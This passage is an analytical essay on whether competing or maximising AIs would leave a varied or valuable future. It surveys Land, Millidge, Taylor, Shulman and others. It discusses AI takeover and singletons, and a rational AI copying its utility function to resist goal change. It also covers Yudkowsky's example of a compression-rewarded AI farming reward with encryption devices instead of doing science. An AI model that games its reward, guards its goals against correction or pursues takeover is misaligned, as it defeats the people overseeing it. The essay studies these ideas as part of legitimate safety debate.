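The usual reply is that this variety is temporary. The mind would dismantle its mines and ships once they had no further use, just as JoshuaFox expects it to melt down its computers for wire. This seems right if the goal is to make paperclips, though settling a large part of the observable universe would take billions of years, so the variety could last through most of what ever happens. The reply is wrong for other goals. A mind that wanted its paperclips to last as long as possible would keep repair crews, and a mind calculating pi could never dismantle its computers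 because the calculation never ends.

A goal that adds up linearly can also require variety directly. A mind that scored one point for each species of beetle, and nothing for extra beetles of the same species, would want endless different species and would make each population no larger than necessary. The allocation example produces uniformity because its goal counts units of the same thing. But counting kinds doesn't guarantee an interesting world, since a mind that wanted as many different strings of digits as possible could fill the galaxy with random noise.

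### Goals that can be satisfied

A paperclip maximiser always wants more paperclips. But a mind with a bounded goal, one whose score has an upper limit, may get nearly everything it wants from a small part of the universe, so one might expect it to leave the rest alone.

A limited goal doesn't guarantee that a mind will stop using resources. Bostrom gives the example of a mind that wants exactly 32 paperclips and keeps recounting them. It would stop only if its goal also included a penalty for using resources or a preference for leaving things as they are.

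A bounded goal makes more difference when a mind has neighbours. Suppose a mind with *x* galaxies scores *x*/(*x* + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. With 99 galaxies, it already scores 0.99. A war would leave it with 9,999 galaxies if it won and none if it lost. Winning would raise its score only to 0.9999, so it should fight only if its chance of winning is above 99%. A mind that scored itself by the number of galaxies it held would fight at any chance above 1%. The bounded mind would much rather make a treaty, and its neighbours could go on living in their own way. If it had no neighbours and nothing to lose by expanding, it might take everything, just as the other mind would. So the argument that one mind would make everything alike depends much more on the absence of rivals when that mind's goal is bounded.

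### Could such a future still be worth something?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks that people who say we should be happy for our AI descendants, whatever they choose to do, are imagining AI as a child they have raised. He thinks it would be just as accurate to imagine a corporation they have created. An "automated PepsiCo" might spread through the universe and maximise profit, or some strange equivalent of it. He allows that this could have moral value but thinks it far from obvious. He also thinks some AIs not aligned with human preferences could be good successors. One of his examples is a civilisation that evolves inside a simulation of the Earth and then receives control of the real world, though he admits this is an implausible way to build AI.

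Matthew Barnett is more optimistic. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he starts from total utilitarianism, the view that the best future contains the greatest total of well-being, whoever has it. On this view it doesn't matter in itself whether AIs want what humans want. A civilisation of conscious paperclip makers might get satisfaction from each new paperclip, much as a person does from a luxury wristwatch, and Barnett doesn't think wanting the watch is much nobler. He also doubts that real AIs would want anything so odd. They will probably learn from human writing, and he expects them to pick up many human ideas about value, though he accepts that a mind could understand those ideas without sharing the preferences. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he adds that he would be happy to bring such AIs into the legal system.

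One objection is that a civilisation which produces happiness only as a by-product will produce much less than one that aims at it. Barnett answers that a future under human control would hardly aim at it either. Few people are total utilitarians, and he expects most people to spend their new wealth on themselves and their families. The number of conscious AIs would then depend mainly on whether conscious workers were cheaper than unconscious ones, which would be much the same whoever was in charge. He concludes that, for a total utilitarian, aligning AI with human preferences could be good or bad. He still favours alignment, largely because it would benefit people alive now.

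Barnett's argument is a reasonable challenge to anyone who assumes that a future without human values must be worthless. It gives less support to the idea that a single maximiser would create a valuable future, because Barnett mostly has in mind a society of many AIs with fairly familiar wants. His conscious paperclip makers could also all be alike, so they might make the future valuable without making it varied. And if they worked for a mind that cared only about the number of paperclips, it would have a reason to turn them into paperclips too once there was no more metal to collect and they were no longer useful.

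## The view that the winning goal is intelligence itself

The philosopher Nick Land thinks that a mind able to improve itself would come to want improvement above everything else, and that minds with other goals would lose to it, so the long run would end in intelligence producing more intelligence. He finds it hard to believe that a paperclip maximiser could redesign its own mind many times, learn all of physics and take over a galaxy, and still want paperclips.

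Land expects superintelligence to kill us all. Even so, he has followers in San Francisco who talk of bringing about an AI takeover as fast as possible, according to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026).

### Land's argument

Land accepts most of instrumental convergence. He calls the shared means, such as survival and resources, "Omohundro drives" after the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, whose website, Self-Aware Systems, also lists replication and self-improvement. Bostrom treats such things as means to some further end, but Land denies that there is one. In his post *Against Orthogonality*, quoted in Malcolm Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), Land claims that every end in nature is an overgrown means: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value."

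Parental love is an example. Our ancestors left more descendants if they looked after their children, but people now love their children for their own sake, including adopted children who carry none of their genes. Land expects something similar to happen with intelligence. A mind might first seek it as a means to something else, and later for its own sake. He singles out intelligence because it improves all the other means, and because a smarter mind is better at making itself smarter.

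But if means can turn into ends, many different means can do so. Humans ended up valuing love, play, status and sugar, and these ends often conflict. Land's premise explains where ends come from, but he needs a further argument to show that one of them will beat the rest.

In *Stupid Monsters*, Land doubts that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible. He argues that a very intelligent mind has to work on itself, so it would examine its goals as well as its methods. His evidence is that evolution failed to make humans devote their lives to spreading their genes. Yudkowsky uses the same fact to argue that it is hard to give a mind the goal one intends, and his reading seems better. Humans never had the goal of spreading their genes, so their history shows that a process can fail to instil a goal, not that a mind can give up a goal it has.

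Land's best argument is in *Will-to-Think*, where he adapts a well-known thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. Land's pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it might also change his values in ways he couldn't predict without taking it. Land argues that anyone who refuses this pill must trust something more than intelligence to guide them to do the right thing, and so cannot consistently use reasoning to defend the refusal. He thinks the practical question is which side would win, and he expects it to be the side that chooses greater intelligence.

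Gandhi could also look for a safer pill, or first work out which changes to his values he would regard as improvements. Or he might take the pill to serve the values he already has. Suppose he expects to save 1,000 lives without the pill. With it, he would save 3,000 if his values survived and none if they didn't. He should take it if the chance that they survive is above one in three, even if he doesn't care about intelligence for its own sake.

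However, the same arithmetic gives Land some support. Suppose Gandhi is offered a long series of pills, each of which triples his abilities and has an independent 90% chance of leaving his values intact. Every pill is a good bet, but after twenty, the chance that he still has his old values is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A mind that accepts every good bet on its own improvement could easily end up with different goals, though we can't tell from the example what they would be.

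### The cost of a stupid goal

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) defends Land's conclusion in a more orderly way, by separating two claims that people often run together. It accepts logical orthogonality, the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible. But it rejects empirical orthogonality, the claim that goals like maximising paperclips remain likely when real minds train, compete and rewrite themselves. It does not suggest that the winners would be kind.

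The argument is that keeping a narrow goal puts an agent at a disadvantage. A paperclip maximiser must hold on to its concept of a paperclip while its picture of the world changes completely. It must keep treating paperclips as its highest goal even after discovering that the goal was an accident of training. It must also reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, while defending itself against rivals that have accepted them.

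At first, the mind knows paperclips as pieces of bent wire that hold paper together. Later it has to decide whether something counts as a paperclip if there is no paper left, if it is the size of a molecule, or if it exists only in a simulation. The original goal doesn't settle these cases. The mind can choose the most faithful interpretation it can find, but this takes effort, and the author expects such a mind to lose ground to minds that pursue power more directly.

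How far a mind falls behind by looking after its goal depends on the share of its growth this takes up, which the essay does not estimate. Suppose two minds grow at 3% a year, and one of them loses a millionth of that growth to looking after its goal. After a million years the other would be only about 3% ahead, and nothing can keep growing at 3% for that long. The share might also shrink as the mind grows, since a definition of "paperclip" takes up no more room in a large mind than in a small one. And the mind could put off the hard cases until it had beaten its rivals.

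The usual objection to Land is that a mind could do science and build computers just to make paperclips, so it would act as if it valued intelligence for as long as that helped it make them. The essay's reply is that selection also favours minds whose motives stay coherent through repeated self-revision and surprises. This is a fair point about minds that cannot fully check their own successors. But "intelligence" is hardly easier to define than "paperclip", and a mind that wanted intelligence would also have to keep the meaning of that goal stable.

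Omohundro's theory creates another problem for Land. *Energy encryption*, a blog post about a conference where Omohundro spoke, reports his claim that a rational AI would copy its utility function, the formal statement of its goals, and store the copies somewhere safe. If that function changed, the AI's actions would no longer make sense. So one of the drives that Land regards as the only real purposes is to preserve whatever purpose an agent already has.

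The essay also appeals to human history. Intelligence, unlike a claw, is useful in almost every way of life, and it seems to extend old motives to new pursuits. A primate's interest in status or in the next valley has led to rockets, category theory and ruinous obsessions with chess. The author thinks it strange to imagine a machine that fully understands gravity but pursues its goal as rigidly as a bacterium swimming towards sugar.

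This is good evidence that motives can broaden, but weaker evidence that they converge on intelligence, because human motives have spread in many directions, including religious devotion as well as science. People also don't usually lose a motive when they learn where it came from. For example, few parents love their children less after reading about evolution.

### Drift without a destination

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, agrees with Land that minds don't divide neatly into a part that learns and a separate part that holds goals unaffected by learning. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, she disagrees with him about what follows. Land rejects the "orthogonal" view, in which intelligence and goals are independent, in favour of a "diagonal" one, in which more intelligence leads towards one particular goal. Taylor thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two.

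Intelligence affects goals partly by making them more consistent. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap. A trader could keep offering them swaps until they had no money left. A more intelligent mind would notice the problem and revise its preferences. But it could solve the problem by ranking either tea or cocoa first, and greater intelligence would not determine which. Taylor similarly argues that ideally rational minds can still differ in beliefs that no evidence could settle.

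A mind also needs to extend its goals as it learns about things it could not previously imagine. Taylor asks how a rabbit would want computers arranged around the stars. The rabbit has no preference, and human preferences about such things are not much better developed. In the discussion under her post, she writes that anything we pass on to the far future would have to be translated, and that the translation would differ from the original.

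If Taylor is right, the future could go in many directions, most of them unrecognisable to us. But any one of these futures might still be uniform, if a single mind's goal happened to drift towards filling space with copies.

She also points out that the dispute might make little visible difference for millions of years. A paperclip maximiser and a machine devoted to human welfare would both have reason to start by turning most of the Earth into computers, harvesting the Sun's energy and sending probes across the galaxy.

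### How the lovers of intelligence could lose

Selection might also work against minds that value intelligence for its own sake. Suppose a mind divides 100 units of resources between thinking and building. If it puts *x* units into thinking, it grows at a rate proportional to

√(*x*(100 − *x*)).

An even split is best, because plans are useless without resources to carry them out. A mind that enjoys thinking and puts 80 units into it scores 40 instead of 50, so it grows four-fifths as fast. Compounding would therefore eliminate the minds that value intelligence for its own sake, although it was supposed to make them win. The winner would treat intelligence purely as a means. Under a different formula, in which more thinking always led to faster growth, both kinds of mind would spend everything on thinking, and selection would favour neither.

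Land's defenders could reply that real intelligence includes knowing when to stop thinking and build. But if intelligence means whatever mixture of abilities wins, the claim that intelligence wins is true by definition, and we can't infer from it what the winners will be like.

One reader of the 2026 essay objected that ants do well without much intelligence. In a world where small programs could replicate using almost no resources and copy useful tricks from one another, vast numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might overwhelm a few highly intelligent ones. If the number of simple programs doubled every hour and the number of sophisticated ones doubled every day, a population that started with one of each would have nearly 17 million simple programs and two sophisticated ones after 24 hours. Even if each simple program had only a millionth of the resources of a sophisticated one, the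 simple programs together would have about eight times the resources of the two sophisticated ones.

A commenter on the essay replied that ants aren't competing with us to control the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This may be true of ants but is less convincing for bacteria. Doctors have fought tuberculosis for well over a century without eradicating it. Whether large minds could keep small replicators under control probably depends on how quickly each side can change.

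A narrow goal might also need to win only once. A paperclip maximiser that became a singleton could stop the competition before anything wiser overtook it. The essay treats this as the strongest objection and replies that ruling for ever would be extremely difficult, because the ruler would have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants. This shows that the ruler would need a great deal of intelligence, but not that it would value intelligence for its own sake. The essay also points out that real neural networks don't keep their goals in a protected place, so the ruler's goal might drift. Without rivals, though, selection would not steer that drift towards intelligence.

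The author names several findings that would count against the view:

- AI models keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world, even as they become more capable.
- Systems that can modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting towards a general wish for more options.
- Agents that optimise for intelligence regularly lose to agents with narrow goals in complex environments.
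- Reflection does not tend to unsettle narrow goals, in people or in machines.

The author adds that the view would be "much less comforting" if a singleton locked in a narrow goal early, even if the view were true in the long run. Experiments on current AI systems are most relevant to whether training targets survive. The contest between agents would be a more decisive test, but someone would first have to build an agent that wants intelligence for its own sake and show that it doesn't want it just as a means to other goals. One sympathetic reader struggled to turn the view into a claim definite enough to bet on.

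### An argument from physics

Effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, reach a similar conclusion from thermodynamics. A living thing stays ordered by taking in useful energy and giving off heat. The movement's founders argue that matter in a steady flow of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that capture and use up more of that energy. They see life, industry and machine intelligence as stages of this process and think people should help it along. Land similarly describes intelligence as something that creates pockets of order.

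How fast something uses energy is a poor guide to its intelligence. Per kilogram, a human body gives off roughly 1.4 watts of heat, thousands of times as much as the Sun, which seems to fit a link between energy use and intelligence. But a kilogram of firewood that burns up in an hour gives off about 4,000 watts. A civilisation that wanted only to use up energy might do better to burn fuel than to become more intelligent.

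Even if the universe tended towards intelligence, it wouldn't follow that anyone should welcome it. Pollack makes a similar point against Land, who dismisses ordinary human concerns as "monkey business". Pollack writes that he is "with the monkeys" whether or not there are purposes beyond nature. He believes there may be, and he denies that Land can know otherwise. If there are none, he argues, he is free to choose any goal, and he would choose human happiness and harmony.

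### A machine that wants to learn

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed a specific goal that sounds much like Land's. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he traces curiosity, mathematics, music, art and comedy to a single drive to find shorter descriptions of what one has observed. A mind earns reward only by finding a shorter description than the one it had.

For example, suppose a lamp flashes on and off in strict alternation. Before a mind notices the pattern, it needs 1,000 bits to record 1,000 observations. Afterwards it might need only 20, so it earns a one-time reward of 980 bits. Random flashes earn nothing because no shorter description exists. Once the mind has understood the lamp, it has to look elsewhere for something new that it can learn. This gives it a kind of boredom, which Yudkowsky feared a maximiser would lack.

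Schmidhuber presented the idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, in a talk on the "algorithmic principle" behind creativity, science and humour (The New Atlantis, 2009). He suggested that an AI with this goal would do science and make art. Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, objected that it would find something much easier to do instead.

The AI could build a device that takes a very regular message, such as a million ones in a row, and encrypts it with a secret key. The result looks random, so the AI needs about a million bits to record it. Then the device reveals the key, which might be only 256 bits long. The AI can now describe everything it saw in a few hundred bits, and it collects a reward of almost a million. The device then chooses another key and starts again. A warehouse full of these devices would earn more reward than scientific discoveries could,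 so the AI would have no reason to do science.

Yudkowsky's objection shows that a drive which produces science in humans might produce something worthless in a mind that pursued it without limit. It doesn't refute Schmidhuber's account of human curiosity, because people can't easily build such devices and they want other things besides compression.

Land could reply that an AI absorbed in its own puzzles would soon lose to one that studied the real world. This is plausible as long as there are rivals. But then competition, not love of learning, would keep the AI studying the real world, and an AI that had already won could devote itself to its own puzzles.

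### Is "more intelligence" just another paperclip?

People who fear that competition will leave nothing except growth could reasonably see Land's future as an example of that outcome. Every star would power machines that designed better machines. Friendship and music would survive only if they made minds more capable.

Land does not seem to mind. He discusses a scenario in which a machine built to answer questions turns the Earth into equipment for pressing its own reward button. He urges the machine to forget the button, improve its intelligence and rebuild the solar system as computers. In another post, *Hell-Baked*, he argues that everything of value came from relentless selection, and that whatever escapes selection decays. Bostrom, by contrast, regards competition as a threat to what we value.

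The 2026 essay gives a more attractive answer. The author argues that becoming more intelligent, unlike making paperclips, cannot consist of repetition. A system that fills the universe with copies of one thing has stopped improving, and better systems will overwhelm it. The author grants that present human values are fragile, but doubts that value in general is. If value means richer thought, understanding, agency and beauty, human brains may not be the only things that can produce it.

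This answer depends on there always being more to learn. If there is a limit to what can be learned in physics and engineering, a mind could discover the best possible computer, and it would then have good reason to copy it everywhere. Mathematics would still provide new problems, but the result might be a galaxy of identical machines proving different theorems.

The essay's account of value also leaves out experience. A universe of growing intelligence could contain much of value if understanding requires conscious experience. But if machines can prove theorems and design their successors without feeling anything, their universe could be as empty of value as Bostrom's economy of unconscious modules, however many new ideas it contained.

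## The view that competition builds cooperation and recognisable values

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that competition can produce things we value, since humans evolved under harsh Malthusian competition and ended up with friendship, curiosity and a sense of fairness. He concludes that any model in which such competition leaves nothing of value must contain a mistake. He made this argument in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, where he asked what would happen if no single AI took over and trillions of them competed instead. He was responding to the usual fear, which he takes from Alexander's essay on Moloch, that these AIs would all become identical seekers of power. He adds that plankton stay diverse under similar pressure, though he doesn't suppose that they have values.

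### Drives as solutions to problems

Millidge thinks that the basic human drives solve problems many other creatures also face. Affection is useful because animals that are friends help each other when they are in trouble. Play and curiosity help a creature learn, because one that only repeats what has worked before never finds anything better. Anger makes people punish cheats. He thinks even envy is useful, since it sets people against anyone who is becoming powerful enough to ignore everybody else.

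Ideas such as duty, charity and honour came later. Children are not born with them, so societies had to make them teachable, and each generation made them a little more abstract. Liberalism let people cooperate despite disagreeing about important things, and Millidge says liberal societies outcompeted most others in the 18th and 19th centuries. He expects societies of AIs to invent something similar. He also thinks these ideas are easier to instil in language models than the underlying innate drives, because the models have been trained on a great deal of text about such ideas.

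Millidge disagrees with Alexander about slack, the spare resources that let a creature do something other than compete. Alexander thinks slack protects the things people value. Millidge thinks that creatures with slack mostly drift at random, and that this rarely produces anything good.

Human history shows that competition can produce values like ours, but we can't tell from it how often this happens, for the reason Bostrom gave about evolutionary progress in general. Dogs are affectionate too, but they and people share ancestors that cared for their young, so they are not independent cases. Ants evolved cooperation separately, but nobody has shown that they feel friendship. One commenter on the talk suggested that evolution could have produced tool-using omnivores whose social instincts differed from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's.

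Continued competition may not preserve what earlier competition built. Fish evolved eyes under natural selection, but some populations that settled in dark caves later lost them.

### Six conditions

Millidge lists six conditions under which he expects cooperative values to evolve.

- Many agents have roughly equal power, so a group can restrain any one of them.
- Agents can gain from dealing with one another, as they do in trade. Two agents with exactly opposite goals cannot.
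- Cheating is a real threat, so agents need ways to prevent it.
- Agents remember past dealings, and reputations spread.
- They can communicate well enough to make agreements.
- They cannot work out the best action in every case, so they follow general rules such as "thou shalt not steal".

Cooperation could survive without the threat of cheating, and probably without the limit on calculation. Millidge includes both because he thinks much of human morality depends on them. Honesty would hardly count as a virtue among people who could not lie. A mind that could always predict whether a theft would go unpunished would not need a rule against stealing.

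### Why it matters whether they meet again

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory, shows why agents need memory. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each, though they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

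Now suppose that after every round there is a chance *m* that they will meet again. Each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects for ever. A player who keeps cooperating can expect a total of

3 + 3*m* + 3*m*² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − *m*).

A player who defects at once gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of

5 + *m* ÷ (1 − *m*).

Cooperation does at least as well as defection if *m*, the chance of meeting again, is at least one half, because multiplying both totals by 1 − *m* gives the condition 3 ≥ 5 − 4*m*. At 90%, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting 14, while at 25%, cooperating earns 4 and defecting about 5.3.

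The players also need to know who cheated. If they discover only half of all defections, *m* has to be at least two-thirds. If they know in advance which round is last, they will defect in it, which leaves them nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first. Millidge thinks AIs, which could live indefinitely and remember everything, would have less trouble with either problem than humans do.

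Permanent punishment is a poor policy for players who make mistakes, because a single error ends cooperation for good. Millidge recommends forgiving tit-for-tat instead. A player using it cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's last move but overlooks an occasional defection. Millidge mistakenly describes the player as defecting in the first round. He also calls the strategy optimal, but no strategy is best against every opponent. Against a partner who always cooperates, for example, a player would do better by defecting every time.

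Two players who always defect also have no incentive to switch, however likely they are to meet again, because a player who cooperated alone would get 0 instead of 1. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

### When one player is much stronger

In the example, a player who defects loses 2 points in every later round, because the other stops cooperating. A much stronger player might hardly notice. Suppose it can take what it wants by force, and gets *x* points a round after cooperation breaks down, where the weaker player's refusal would otherwise have held it to 1. Cooperation now pays for the stronger player only if

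*m* ≥ 2 ÷ (5 − *x*).

The chance of meeting again has to be at least two-thirds when *x* is 2, and at least 80% when *x* is 2.5. If *x* is more than 3, the stronger player does better by defecting even if the two are certain to keep meeting for ever.

Weaker players can sometimes deter a stronger one from defecting by acting together. Millidge stresses that being more powerful than any other player is different from being more powerful than all of them combined. Suppose one AI has a strength of 6 and ten others have a strength of 1 each. It could beat any of them alone, but the ten together could still deter it. If its strength rose to 11, they could not. They would have to organise before that happened, although each would prefer to let the other nine take the risk.

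Millidge accepts that none of this restrains a singleton. He agrees with Yudkowsky that if one AI does take over, the outcome depends entirely on its goals.

### What machines might do to the conditions

AIs might cooperate much better than people. They could exchange states of mind directly instead of putting them into words, and they could inspect one another's thoughts for any intention to cheat. Millidge thinks many human values would disappear if inspection made cheating impossible, but he isn't sure that this would be bad. AIs might also merge instead of trading. An AI that cared only about paperclips and one that cared only about staplers would have less to offer each other than two humans, who want many things at different times.

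He thinks ancient empires stopped growing because rulers had to rely on other people. A pharaoh's general might seize the throne, and the pharaoh's tax collectors might keep the taxes. An AI could instead send exact copies of itself and stay in constant contact with them. Minds might then combine into much larger "super-minds", as single cells once combined into animals.

Millidge concedes that the super-minds might all end up as a singleton. He hopes that it would have better values than a paperclip maximiser, because it would have had to attract its members, and minds that didn't care about paperclips would have no reason to join a mind that did. A commenter replied that they might have a reason. If a stapler-lover had 1% of the bargaining power, the merged mind could care 99% about paperclips and 1% about staplers, and both might gain. But if staplers took as many resources to make as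 paperclips, and the merged mind simply added up the two scores with those weights, it would make only paperclips. A bargain of this kind preserves what the members already wanted without making it any kinder, and joining wouldn't be much of a choice if the alternative was destruction.

The speed of light would limit how far one mind could spread. A signal takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, so a colony there would need its own mind, which might gradually develop different goals. Millidge expects the rate of this divergence to determine how large a region can share a single set of values. Even within a super-mind, some parts might start copying themselves at the expense of the whole, as cancer cells do. The result could therefore be a varied world even if nobody wanted variety, but that world would not necessarily be good.

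### Older versions of the hope

Alexander himself had imagined competition leading to cooperation in *The Goddess of Everything Else* (2015), a fable on his blog Slate Star Codex. The Goddess of Cancer creates life and orders it to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. The Goddess of Everything Else encourages cooperation without asking anyone to disobey. She shows single cells that they can multiply faster by joining into animals, then shows animals the advantages of packs and hives, and warring tribes that trade and art will make them richer. Each time, the Goddess of Cancer tries to set the members of these groups against one another, which does damage but doesn't undo the change. In the end, humans lose their old nature altogether and spread across the stars as billions of beings, "every one different".

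The last step differs from the earlier ones. Selection explains why cells that joined together spread, because they left more descendants than cells that did not. But the humans at the end have stopped caring about multiplying, and the fable does not explain why a few who still cared would not overtake the rest.

In *What Technology Wants*, a post on his blog The Technium, *Wired* co-founder Kevin Kelly argues that technology as a whole tends to become more diverse, more complex and more beautiful. By "wants" he means tendencies, and he says the system is not conscious, at least so far. He reasons that, for many problems, physics and mathematics allow only a few good solutions, so inventors anywhere will find similar ones. He would like to test this by comparing many civilisations, but has only one to study.

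Kelly's 2010 book of the same name adds sentience to the list, according to David Nye's review in American Scientist (2011). He seems to mean something closer to computation than to feeling. His example, quoted in The Common Reader's *The Technium, and how Kevin Kelly Changed His Mind*, is decision-making built into the smallest bolt or plastic knob. The same article finds his case for beauty the weakest.

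Nye, a historian of technology, thinks one could just as plausibly say that technology wants to eliminate or dominate human beings. He also asks why, if technological progress is so beneficial, people have developed so many poisons, computer viruses and weapons. Those inventions make technology more diverse, so Kelly could be right that variety increases even if he is wrong about its value.

The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) held a religious version of this view. He believed that evolution leads towards greater complexity and consciousness, and that minds will eventually unite at an "Omega Point" without losing their individuality. This slightly resembles Millidge's super-mind, but Teilhard identified the Omega Point with God, which gave him a reason to expect a good outcome. Millidge does not have that reason.

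### Friends and allies

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the algorithms of the brain, replied under the transcript of Millidge's talk. He distinguishes caring about friendship for its own sake from acting in a friendly way because it serves another goal. People who do it for another goal may work out each time whether friendliness helps, or they may follow a habit they formed when it did.

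Millidge's limit on calculation matters because it makes agents rely on habits, but Byrnes thinks such habits are far too easy to drop. As a child he learned to ask his parents to drive him places, and he gave this up almost as soon as it stopped being useful. He used one kind of appointment calendar for five years, then switched after someone suggested a better one. This doesn't require superintelligence, since people of ordinary ability constantly revise habits that no longer suit them.

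The prisoner's dilemma shows how friendship differs from cooperation based on calculation or habit. Suppose two players have been cooperating because they will probably meet again, and then learn that this is the last round. A player who calculates defects immediately, and one who cooperates from habit defects as soon as the thought occurs to her. But a friend might value each of her partner's points at *w* times one of her own. If her partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* to her and defecting is worth 5, so she will cooperate even in the last round if *w* is above two-thirds. Byrnes wants this kind of friendship to exist in the distant future, but doesn't much care whether the other kinds of cooperation survive for their own sake.

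Selection among AIs need not produce real friendship, even though human evolution did. An AI that others could trust in the last round would be a more attractive partner, especially if they could check by reading its mind, but a promise it was unable to break would reassure them just as well without any affection. Indiscriminate affection would also leave an AI open to exploitation, since with *w* above two-thirds it would keep cooperating with a known cheat and get nothing.

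Byrnes also doubts that competition among advanced AIs would most favour affection, play or democracy. An AI that acquired more chips could run more copies of itself and send them to acquire still more chips. He compares this to a horde of zombies. Such an AI would have little need to make friends with strangers.

He goes further and denies that any natural force, whether competition or slack, reliably produces goodness. He connects this with "deep atheism", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's phrase for a fundamental mistrust of Nature and of bare intelligence. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Carlsmith finds this mistrust especially in Yudkowsky's writing. One of Carlsmith's examples is Timothy Treadwell, the subject of Werner Herzog's film *Grizzly Man*, who tried to be gentle with bears until one ate him. In *Notes on deep atheism*, Nielsen (2025) suggests that people often come to this attitude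 through personal tragedy or encounters with nature's brutality, and hold it more as an instinct than as a scientific belief. He also explores a more hopeful attitude he calls "optimistic cosmism".

Millidge agreed with most of this. He replied that competition can produce goodness, as it did in humans, but need not do so. He still thinks some kind of cooperation is likely, though perhaps without the values we would call good. This claim is much weaker than the hope that competition will preserve our values, and easier to defend.

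### Exploring without curiosity

Byrnes says much the same about curiosity, and cites an essay by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. Soares separates three things that people often confuse: the curiosity that humans value for its own sake, the drive that evolved in them, and the useful behaviour that the drive causes. A capable AI needs to notice when something surprises it and investigate until it understands, but it need not enjoy finding out.

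*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book on superintelligence, argues that an AI could investigate odd things without enjoying it, because it could learn from experience how often they turn out to matter. This answers the objection that no calculation would tell an AI to dig up an odd-looking patch of ground, where a curious person might find treasure. If one patch in a thousand hid something worth 500 hours of work, each patch would yield an average of half an hour's worth for 15 minutes of digging, so the AI should keep digging. It would have no reason to add a feeling of delight. The supplement compares adding one to taking a drug that makes people love opening car doors, which would not help them buy groceries and might leave them standing by the car.

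The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes a similar case about play in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*. He explains in a comment under Soares's essay that a kitten has to practise pouncing because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into its skull. Robot cats could share what one of them had learned. They could even explore without any of them being curious. Each robot could commit to one theory of the world and act on it until it succeeded or destroyed itself, and the others could learn from the result.

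Another commenter there objected that even if a superintelligence could plan its investigations without a drive to explore, a mind has to become superintelligent first, and such a drive would help it learn. An AI might then keep the drive. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* accepts that training could give AIs such motives, as evolution gave them to humans, but suggests that an AI might replace its curiosity with something more efficient. That is plausible if the AI values curiosity only as a means to other goals, but if it has come to value curiosity for its own sake, instrumental convergence suggests that it would try to keep it.

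### Cooperation that leaves humans out

Even if Millidge is right and AIs become excellent cooperators, humans might get nothing from it. One commenter on his talk pointed out that people mostly developed cooperation with others of similar power, and that their treatment of other animals is not encouraging. Pigs, for example, gain nothing from the contracts, reputation and good communication that the people running a slaughterhouse depend on.

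The AIs might not be conscious, either. Another commenter, like Bostrom, used corporations as a comparison, and thought a world containing only corporations would be dead. A third thought humans are easy to exploit because they often cooperate even when it doesn't benefit them. He expected fast, selfish replicators to wipe us out before the interesting cooperation began.

Millidge admits he has no good answers, but he makes three suggestions. The first is to give as many AIs as possible decent values, so that they have a strong reason to unite against a paperclip maximiser if somebody builds one. The second is to tolerate differences among those AIs, as long as their values overlap on things that matter to humans. Under both suggestions, people have to supply the good values at the start, and competition only helps protect them.

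The third is to connect human brains directly to computers, so that people can take part in the AIs' society. This would help with communication, one of his six conditions, but it would do less about unequal power, since a faster connection would not by itself give people anything the AIs needed.

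## The view that deliberate choice can match or end the competition

Millidge wants people to give AIs decent values at the start, but AIs with decent values could still lose to ruthless ones. Some people think they need not lose, because an agent that cares about music or friendship can do everything a ruthless competitor does and enjoy its winnings later. Others think the only safe course is to stop the competition, or at least forbid its worst forms.

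### Happiness as cargo

In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), Carl Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilisations starting to settle an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians could expand almost exactly as fast, because they can put off making anyone happy until their probes have reached the most distant galaxies within range.

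Good values would add very little to a probe's load. To settle a new star, a probe needs an AI to run it, star charts, and designs for everything it must build. Shulman thinks this might take many exabytes of storage (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and that instructions to create happy lives might add a billionth to that. The probe could even carry just an order to obey later messages from home. Since fuel, engines and machinery would weigh far more than the data, he suggests the extra instructions might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion.

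A much larger penalty would hardly matter to a civilisation that had no rivals. If its front moved 1% more slowly, it would cover 0.99³, or about 97%, of the volume in the same time.

With a rival next door, the same 1% would be ruinous. Suppose the Locusts set out at the same moment from a star ten light-years away, whoever reaches a place first keeps it, and neither side can travel more than five billion light-years. If the Eudaimonians are slower by a fraction *p*, the places they reach first form a ball around their home with a radius of roughly

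10 ÷ (2*p*) light-years.

(The ball isn't centred on their home, and this ignores the expansion of space during the journey.)

| Speed penalty | Radius of the Eudaimonians' ball | Their share of the reachable volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 light-years | Practically nothing |
| One in a billion | 5 billion light-years | About 31% |
| One in a trillion | 5 trillion light-years | Almost exactly half |

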